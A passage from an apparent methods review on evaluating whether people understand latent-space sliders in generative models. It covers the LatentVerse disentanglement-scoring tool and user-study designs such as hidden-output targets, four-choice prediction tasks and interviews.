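Another option is to analyse the codes without asking anyone to match a target. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, LatentVerse, that takes a table of codes, with labels if available, and produces a report. It separately tests whether the codes form groups, whether different dimensions hold different factors, how the useful information is spread across dimensions, how well the codes predict the labels, and how well they withstand added noise. Each report contains scores and charts, and a language model can add a short summary.

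These reports are much easier to repeat than a user study. The web and command-line versions give the same numbers to within one part in a billion. Alafrange and colleagues also checked the tests on artificial codes with a known structure. A simple classifier recovered the groups perfectly when the codes formed five clear groups, but was only 23% accurate when they had no such structure, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

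Three researchers tried the tool on data from their own fields. They found it useful, but could not trace a reported result back to individual samples. One said the reports "take some trust that the tool correctly generated the answers". Alafrange and colleagues have since added a panel that explains each calculation and a way to export the results for each sample.

LatentVerse computes disentanglement scores, including DCI and MIG, from the codes without moving a control or examining the resulting picture, so it cannot show whether people would understand a set of sliders. Given the correct widths and heights, its scores could distinguish model A from model B. They would differ little between B and C, although blind search takes one pass in B and more than 100 in C. The tool would be more useful for deciding which models to test with people.

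### New targets with the output hidden

Researchers could test understanding more directly by hiding the live output. After some practice, the user would see a new starting picture, its slider positions and a new target. They would set the sliders without seeing the result, and the program would then show how close they came. Users could no longer follow the score, but those who knew that slider 2 controls height could still move it in the right direction. To see whether practice had helped, the researchers could compare the user's accuracy with their accuracy before practice and with the result of leaving the sliders alone.

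In another version, participants would see a slider movement and choose which of four pictures it would produce. Participants in Ross and colleagues' guessing task could often rely on resemblance alone, so the wrong answers need to be chosen carefully. Resemblance would help much less if all four pictures came from the same starting image, each with a different slider moved.

The new targets should also include kinds of output that the user did not practice on. A user who has learned what a slider does to adult faces may predict its effect on other adults correctly but be wrong about children. Testing both would show whether the user understands the slider in general or only for the kind of face they practiced on.

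Interviews can reveal what users believe about a model as well as what they can do with it. Ross and colleagues describe a study by Kulesza and others, who recorded people talking about a different kind of model and subtracted the number of false statements from the number of true ones. This method detects confident mistakes that a matching task might miss, but someone has to transcribe every interview and classify every statement. It also counts only what people can put into words, so someone who understands a slider but can't describe it might do well on a task with the output hidden but score poorly in an interview.
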